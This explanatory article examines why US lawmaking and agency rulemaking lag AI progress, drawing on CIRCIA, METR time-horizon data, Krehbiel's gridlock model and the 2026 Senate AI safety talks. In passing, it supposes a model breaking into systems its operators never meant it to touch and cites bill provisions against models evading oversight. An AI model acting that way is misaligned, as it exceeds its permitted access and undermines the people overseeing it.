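# Institutional gridlock and whether AI oversight can keep pace with AI capabilities

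## What is institutional gridlock, and how does a rule for AI get made?

Institutional gridlock is the failure of a law-making or rule-making body to act because its procedures let a minority, or an even split, block a decision. People use the term most often about the United States Congress, but the same thing happens in regulatory commissions. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the worry is usually that companies keep releasing more powerful models while a binding federal rule can take years. Axios, in *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy*, judged in June 2026 that Congress was on course to fail to regulate AI, as it often has with new technology.

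Suppose Congress wants every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to report serious incidents to the government, such as a model breaking into a computer system that its operators never meant it to touch. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) sets up a similar duty for cyberattacks on power companies, hospitals and other essential services, so its history is a fair guide to where the time would go in making an AI version.

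### From bill to binding rule

A member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill containing the reporting duty. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair can stop it by never scheduling a vote. If the committee approves it, the majority party's leaders can still keep it off the floor. A bill that passes the House faces similar obstacles in the Senate, plus two more. A minority can usually hold off the final vote unless sixty of the hundred senators agree to end debate (the filibuster), and a single senator can block the chamber's shortcuts, which require unanimous consent. Each of these is a veto point, a stage at which one person or group can stop a proposal. Many bills don't follow the textbook sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

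Both chambers must then approve identical text, so a bill can fail even after each chamber has passed its own version, if the House and Senate cannot agree on wording. A one-page chart by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson shows the president's options. The president may sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does nothing for ten days, the bill becomes law only if Congress is in session.

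With AI, the wording most likely to cause trouble concerns preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on large AI models, so a federal duty raises the question of whether companies must still obey the state ones. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) blame all-or-nothing preemption proposals for stalling earlier bills. They propose that federal law override state law only on biological weapons and cybersecurity, leaving the rest of the preemption debate for later.

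If the bill passes, the statute will probably still leave open which developers must report, what counts as a serious incident, and how many hours they have to report it. Congress usually hands such questions to a federal agency, mainly because agencies have the technical staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains. A rule that an agency makes under this delegated power binds people just as a statute does. As an appeals court wrote in 1987, "the agency stands in the place of Congress and makes law". But the agency cannot go beyond what the statute allows, and without a statute on AI incidents it could not create a reporting duty on its own.

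Congress also chooses the agency. It could pick an ordinary department, whose head the president can fire at will, or an independent agency, usually led by a multi-member commission, that Congress meant to shield from direct presidential control. The standard example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. One party may hold at most three of its five seats, and for over a century the statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", as quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the members of such agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent”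 Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. A president who disliked the reporting duty could therefore dismiss the commissioners who favoured it.

The agency now has to write the rule, normally by notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. It reads the comments, changes the text if it sees reason to, and publishes a final rule with its responses to them. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after that. Under the good cause exception, an agency may go straight to a final rule if the full process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

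Before publishing a significant rule, at both the proposed and the final stage, the agency must also send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House, which checks its costs and benefits and its fit with the president's policies. This veto point was created by executive orders, which are written directives from a president to federal agencies. Because an executive order needs no vote, a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI at the start of his second term, while President Clinton's 1993 order on White House review is still in force.

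An agency that needs to act quickly can also issue guidance, a document that explains how it interprets the law or what it would like companies to do. Guidance needs no comment period, but it isn't legally binding, so a developer would not break the law by ignoring a recommendation to report incidents.

A final rule can still be challenged after it is published. A company can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory power, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Congress can overturn the rule through a fast-track procedure or forbid the agency to spend money on it. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

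CIRCIA, a federal law on reporting cyber incidents, has been through most of this process. President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022. Its core duty is to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 15 March 2024 to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA's web page *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* lists ten public listening sessions, a proposal on 4 April 2024 and a comment period that ran until 3 July. At that stage, the Congressional Research Service expected a final rule in 2025 and the duty to take effect in 2026, according to its report *CIRCIA* (2024).

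CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal reporting duties. CISA planned more public meetings for 2026, but a lapse in its parent department's funding delayed them, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Funding lapses happen when Congress and the president fail to agree on spending, so gridlock between them can slow a rule that Congress ordered years before. The draft reached the White House on 1 October 2026. Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text was still secret, but companies could ask to meet the reviewers, who have often cleared final rules in a few weeks. On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate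 Waits* that the rule was still pending. More than four and a half years after CIRCIA was signed, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

### Four kinds of inaction

People tend to call any missing rule gridlock. It helps to separate four situations, because each has a different cure.

Suppose Congress had given the AI reporting duty to a new six-seat commission, and required four members for a meeting and four votes for a rule. If three commissioners favour the rule and three oppose it, the commission is deadlocked and cannot adopt it. If three commissioners have left and the president has named no successors, the commission lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The remaining three could not vote on the rule even if they all supported it. A new appointment might solve either problem, but changing the voting threshold would not help a commission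 that cannot meet.

In a procedural delay, the agency has the power and apparently the will to act, but the required steps take time. The cyber rule seems to have been in this position since 2022. Shorter procedures or more staff might help.

A government can also deliberately choose not to regulate. It can have every seat filled, a clear majority and plenty of time, and decide that no rule is better. The second Trump administration announced that it would put innovation ahead of safety in AI. The usual argument, which Axios found in both parties, is that strict rules could let China win the AI race. Critics answer that powerful models without adequate guardrails are themselves a danger to national security. Whoever is right, a choice like this is a policy decision rather than gridlock, and anyone who wants to change it would need to persuade the people in charge or replace them.

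The four are hard to tell apart from outside. An official who prefers no rule seldom has to defend that position, since an empty seat or a long review produces the same result. A draft that has sat in the White House for six weeks looks the same whether the reviewers are busy or unwilling. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that even before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court had allowed President Trump to remove members of the National Labor Relations Board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Such removals leave seats empty, whatever their purpose. Congress is also a mixed case. Axios noted that Democrats are divided over how aggressively to regulate AI, and if no majority supports any particular bill, abolishing the filibuster would not produce a law.

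### The pacing problem

The idea that law trails technology is much older than the current argument about AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could still steer it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then many people also have an interest in the technology staying as it is. Collingridge thought governments could still act, and recommended, among other things, keeping several technical options open so that a society never depends on one. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time fits AI poorly because the early stage recurs.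 Each generation of models brings abilities that nobody has studied yet, and it comes from companies that already have customers, money and lobbyists. A regulator may therefore have to deal with unknown harms and entrenched interests at the same time.

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that technologies develop ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are gridlocked, courts are slow, and rulemaking has become "ossified", meaning that agencies must do so much analysis to defend a rule that they finish fewer rules or give up. This gap is called the pacing problem, and Marchant argued that it leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. One obsolete rule was the 1958 US ban on food additives that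 cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to suspect that about half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses, yet Congress did not revise the ban until 1996. The claim that law is slowing down is less secure than the claim that technology is speeding up, and scholars still dispute how far rulemaking has ossified and why.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Whether oversight can keep pace with AI depends on what one asks of it, and the phrase covers at least three different demands.

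The strictest standard for keeping pace is matching, which means that a suitable rule is in force by the time each new capability reaches the public. An agency that starts writing a rule only after the capability appears will almost never meet this standard. But many risks have come under control without it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often lagged and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned up their exhaust. According to the article, catching up later works only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that governments manage badly, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

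Noticing a danger is a lower bar: news of it has to reach someone who can act on it, early enough for the action to help. The imagined reporting duty is meant to do this, and CISA says its cyber rule is too, by helping victims, spotting trends across industries and warning the next targets. Civil aviation works partly this way, with meticulous records of failures that killed nobody. Regulators do not have to predict each new capability to write a reporting rule, so such a rule can stay useful for longer than one about a particular danger. Some noticing is possible without a binding rule. CISA already invites voluntary reports, and on 9 November 2026 it announced a more detailed form for them. The weakness of voluntary reporting is that a company with something embarrassing to report has the most reason to keep quiet.

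Stopping means being able to halt a harm that is under way, for instance by making a company withdraw a model. Someone must already hold the legal power to do this and be able to use it in days or hours, which leaves no time for a comment period. The US government showed in 2026 that it has something like this power, when it used its authority over exports in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Beier and MacCarthy call this a "kill switch". They object that officials used it arbitrarily and in secret, and they want Congress to tie it to the same standards as any new AI law. They are objecting to the lack of published reasons, outside comment and limits set in advance by Congress, which are the steps that make an ordinary rule slow.

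## How fast are AI capabilities growing compared with the time a rule takes?

The further AI models advance while officials are still at work, the harder it is to match, notice or stop a danger. The best-known estimate of that pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. On 20 November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work.

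### What a time horizon measures

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores give little idea of what a model could do at work. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean, as people often assume, that it can work alone for two hours.

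METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. The AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success p for a task of length t:

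p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The numbers a and b come from the model's results. The model's time horizon is the t at which its chance of success is one half, which is where log t = a/b.

The curve doesn't show how much performance varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would be faster.

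In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. GPT-5 more than doubled that in August, and by December Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein explains in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months. This is only a rough check because the two end points come from different sets of tasks.

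### The arithmetic of waiting

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows over any number of months by

growth = 2^(months/3.6)

The rate has changed over the years. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at about 196 days for the whole series of models since 2019, and at about 131 days since 2023. The November figure equals about 110 days. The table applies all three doubling times to some typical waits.

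| Wait | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day comment period | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| One year | 10-fold | 7-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Two years | 100-fold | 48-fold | 13-fold |
| Four years | 10,000-fold | 2,300-fold | 175-fold |

A two-year wait matters a lot at any of these rates, while a comment period alone matters little.

The calculation assumes a constant rate and is not a forecast. Starting from 27 hours, one year of growth gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Two years give 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Four years give 270,000 hours, more than a century of one person's labour. Nobody could time people on a task that long, so the formula is not very meaningful that far out.

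The rate could rise further. METR estimated in a separate study that progress on Anthropic's benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI itself had probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. Progress could also slow if, for example, the companies ran short of money or chips.

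Errors in the growth rate affect a four-year forecast more than errors in the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only about four months of growth. A 10% error in the doubling time would put growth over four years anywhere from about 4,500-fold to 29,000-fold.

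### Work that is harder to check

Progress on other measures is also fast, but it started from a lower base and is less even. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model at its high-effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

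That is a 16-fold rise in about a year, faster than the time horizon grew. But the index can double only once more, to 83%, because it cannot exceed 100%. The best model still fails on most of the projects, and the other two fail on almost four out of five.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the key findings.

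Three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a top score of 65%, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in less time than a short comment period. The paper also explains why benchmark results tend to run ahead of performance on real work. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and companies sometimes train their models to the test.

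In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor and author Ramez Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the internal horizons at roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

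Naam finds that the 33-fold gap between the benchmark and everyday work is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the 10-fold yearly figure overstates how fast AI is changing ordinary work. If the gap were steady, AI's horizon on everyday work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half and grow at the same rate, so officials could treat METR's chart as an early warning.

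### Horizons and risk

A horizon that is ten times longer does not make a model ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no proper scale, because no unit of AI progress always represents the same increase in ability, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

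In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found a version of this problem. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are 10-fold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of human time. Leading models were already past 30 minutes by March 2025, so this distortion should matter less for recent growth.

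Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure risk. Suppose a certain cyberattack would take an expert 40 hours. A model whose time horizon grows from two hours to four is still of little help with the whole attack, while growth from 27 hours to 54 could put it within reach. Risk can therefore stay flat for several doublings and then jump. It also depends on who can use the model, what its developer has blocked, how well the targets defend themselves and how much harm a failure does to the user. An attacker who can easily try again loses little when half the attempts fail, whereas a hospital could not use a model that got half its prescriptions wrong. This is one reason a model might become dangerous before it becomes reliable enough for ordinary jobs.

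### Which parts of the delay matter

Oversight takes time at four stages. Someone has to notice what the models can do, a legislature or agency has to decide to act, officials have to write the rule, and then they have to enforce it.

Noticing a change in capabilities can be quick. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and at the current pace horizons grow by less than a tenth in that time. Deciding what to do has no fixed length, and the evidence can become outdated in the meantime. If senators spend a year debating a set of test results, the best models will have horizons about ten times as long by the time they vote. Evidence can also become outdated while an agency writes a rule. CISA's cyber reporting rule has been pending for more than four and a half years, of which the comment period took only 90 days, though this may not be typical of US rulemaking.

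The pace of AI progress matters less for enforcement than for rulemaking. If a company hid a break-in, the facts of the case do not change when a better model comes out. But the remedy may lose its value, since an order to withdraw a model achieves little if most customers have already moved to its successor.

How much delay weakens a rule also depends on what the rule contains. Suppose that in March 2025 an agency had proposed extra safety tests for any model with a horizon above eight hours, about eight times that of the best model then on the market. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models would have crossed that line in eleven months, quite possibly before the rule was final. The rule would soon have covered ordinary models as well as the exceptional ones it was meant for. Legal triggers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as compute thresholds,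 can also go out of date.

A duty to report serious incidents does not go out of date in this way, because it names no particular capability. The text the agency began with would still be worth adopting four years later, so the 10,000-fold figure is almost no guide to whether such a rule will be obsolete. Delay still does harm, because in the meantime the government gets no reports of incidents involving increasingly capable models.

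### Why noticing is getting slower

METR's November title ends with a warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One cause is that the tests run out of hard enough tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. The January update had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. It published results on the harder tasks about six months later, in November. If its trend held, time horizons would have more than tripled in that time.

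Longer tasks are also harder to time. A single attempt at a 27-hour task takes a skilled person several working days, and many attempts fail. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Even for the older tasks, METR suggested in March 2026 that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut as large as 60% or none at all.

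Judgment is even harder to test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and people have to grade them. A regulator would therefore have little evidence for predicting when AI could take over the design of AI research.

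METR also has limited staff and no duty to test every model. In May 2026 it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It sees unreleased models and internal data only on terms it agrees with the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it unusually deep access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outside officials cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions without legal power to see the redacted evidence.

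## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI?

A federal statute could give officials a legal right to the evidence that METR now sees only by agreement with the companies. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, though not for lack of proposals. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

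### Sixty votes and a crowded calendar

In the Congress that ends in January 2027, Republicans hold 53 Senate seats, so a bill that every Republican supports still needs seven more votes to end debate. After the majority leader files the motion to end debate, senators wait until the second day to vote on it, and opponents may then use up to 30 more hours. Opponents can insist on these steps before the Senate takes up the bill and again before the final vote, so a contested bill can fill a week or more. The majority leader, John Thune, decides which bills are worth that time.

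Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without waiting for floor time. A senator asks to pass the bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. If a senator objects, the bill is not defeated, but it goes back to waiting for floor time, which the majority leader may never schedule.

Sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to legislation that Congress will pass anyway. They prefer the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. They can also use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue. Supporters of preemption have tried both routes.

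### Krehbiel's model

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel modelled the effects of supermajority rules in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). In the model, each possible policy is a point on a line, and each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their favourite point. For AI, the line could run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (extremely strict rules).

In a hypothetical legislature, seven members prefer laws with strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and existing law is at 3. Four of the seven want a stricter law, and under majority rule they would pass a bill at 6, the median member's preference. If a bill instead needs five votes, the smallest number that meets the Senate's three-fifths threshold in a body of seven, the fifth vote has to come from the member at 3. That member already has their ideal law and opposes any change, so even a mild bill at 4 fails.

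| Existing law | Bill | Members who prefer the bill | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 6 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 | 4 | 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Passes | Passes |
| 1 | 6 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Passes | Fails |

Under the five-vote rule, the member at 3 is the pivot for any stricter law, and the member at 7 is the pivot for any looser one. An existing law between 3 and 7 therefore can't be changed. Krehbiel called this range the gridlock interval.

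The lower half of the table matters most for AI. If AI systems become so capable that the same statutes protect people only as well as a law at 1 used to, the member at 3 would accept any bill between 1 and 5, and a moderate law could pass. The model implies that a fast-moving technology should eventually make a new law possible, as long as the pivotal member notices that the old statutes protect people less well.

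A president who opposes stricter AI regulation widens the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change. If the 100 senators are ranked from least to most eager to regulate AI, a stricter law needs the vote of the 41st to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, so the law would then also need the vote of the 34th senator, who is harder to persuade.

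Krehbiel's model leaves out parties, including the power of chairs and leaders to keep a popular bill off the floor. It also places all policies on a single line, while the argument over AI involves at least two questions: how strict federal rules should be, and whether they should override state laws. A member who wants strict rules may vote against a fairly strict federal bill because it would cancel stricter state laws. A second issue can also help a bill pass by giving each side something to trade.

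Sarah Binder, another political scientist, used New York Times editorials to list the important issues before each Congress and calculated the share that ended without a law. *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999) reports that this share rose when the president's party did not control Congress, when Congress had few moderates, and when the House and Senate disagreed. Binder later found that the 2011–12 Congress left nearly three-quarters of the important issues unresolved. The measure depends on one newspaper's view of what matters, and it does not show whether a majority wanted any particular law.

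Republicans held the presidency and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, so divided government cannot explain Congress's failures to pass a law in those years. Polarization between the parties, differences between the House and Senate, and splits within each party could still explain them.

### Preemption, from the 99–1 vote to the June draft

Congress's first big vote on AI governance was about restricting states rather than AI companies. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. To fit the Senate's rules for reconciliation, senators tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

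The Senate vote to remove the ban on state AI laws overstates the opposition to it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and the ban's main advocate, also voted for removal after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But few senators would defend a ban that came with no federal standard in return.

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws and considered using the defence bill to do so (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The final defence bill left preemption out, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. In a legislative framework sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House asked for a national standard that would displace state laws it considered too burdensome, and advised against creating a new AI regulator.

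Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed proposal to trade federal AI rules for a three-year preemption of state laws on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had three sponsors from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to serious incidents, and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company.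 Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft called for audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The bill did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

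House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would make federal standards a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed it over preemption. Both groups want stricter rules but preferred no federal law to this one.

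Three years is also a long time to hold states back. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would double ten times before states could act again. But the expiry date would give the industry a reason to return to Congress, because the states would regain their powers unless Congress passed a new law.

### September 2026

The best chance of a law came three months later. In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the danger of AI, and on 14 September the heads of several large AI companies called for AI development to slow down. In terms of Krehbiel's model, people who had been content with existing law now saw it as weaker.

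Senators were already negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. On 10 September a bill looked likely as early as the following week, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Three senators led the talks: Thune, who controls the floor; Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that senators differed over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns.

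Other senators sought quicker routes. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies, not the government, would control. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

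By 29 September the main talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and ruled out committee action before the election. On the same day, also the day of a White House accord with AI companies, one senator's objection blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before their release.

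### What the senators disagreed about

The talks covered the three subjects on which most of the other proposals differ: state laws, the duty companies should owe, and the government's power over model releases.

The Senate proposal would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The argument for overriding them is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone, and fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. The argument against is that states have acted while Congress has not, and a weak federal law would leave nobody able to fix its gaps. A compromise is still possible. Beier and MacCarthy's proposal would override state laws only on biological weapons and cybersecurity, and the June draft set a three-year limit.

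The second subject was a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under the Senate proposal, companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). This goes further than the June draft's duty to publish a plan, under which each company would choose its own thresholds for judging risk. The standard for reasonable precautions can also rise as models improve, without a new vote in Congress, but a company cannot know in advance exactly what the law requires. A few days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Rozen reported that companies would have to demonstrate their precautions. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, according to an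 account of that report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026).

The hardest subject was the government's power to block the release of models it judged unsafe. Negotiators wanted the government to have this power and companies to have the right to challenge its decisions in federal court, but they had not settled how far the power would extend or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. One option would have let the commerce secretary send government reviewers to test products.

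Delay affects different people under these designs. If the government must act to block a release, a slow or deadlocked agency lets the model through. The Safety Board bill would have given officials a fixed 45 days, in which time horizons would grow by about a third at METR's latest rate. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the most advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so a slow agency would hold up the company instead. Their bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and allow prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass.

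### Gridlock or disagreement?

If gridlock means that procedure blocks something a majority wants, the Cruz–Klobuchar talks are a poor example. The negotiators did not agree on a text. The committee chair and the majority leader both took part in the talks, so neither committee control nor floor time was the immediate obstacle.

The filibuster still shaped that disagreement, because it meant Cruz needed Democratic votes. In a Senate that worked by simple majority, Republicans could have written a bill without Klobuchar, and it might well have combined broad preemption with weaker duties. Abolishing the filibuster would therefore not necessarily have produced strict oversight of AI. On 14 September Trump said that the government's existing powers were sufficient, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The negotiators' bill might therefore have needed two-thirds of both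 chambers to override a veto.

The Safety Board bill is closer to an example of gridlock, since a single senator stopped it by objecting to a request for unanimous consent. But without a recorded vote, nobody can say whether the bill had 60 supporters, 51 or far fewer.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll that found 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" could mean a published plan or a ban, so a senator can agree with them and still vote against every bill on offer.

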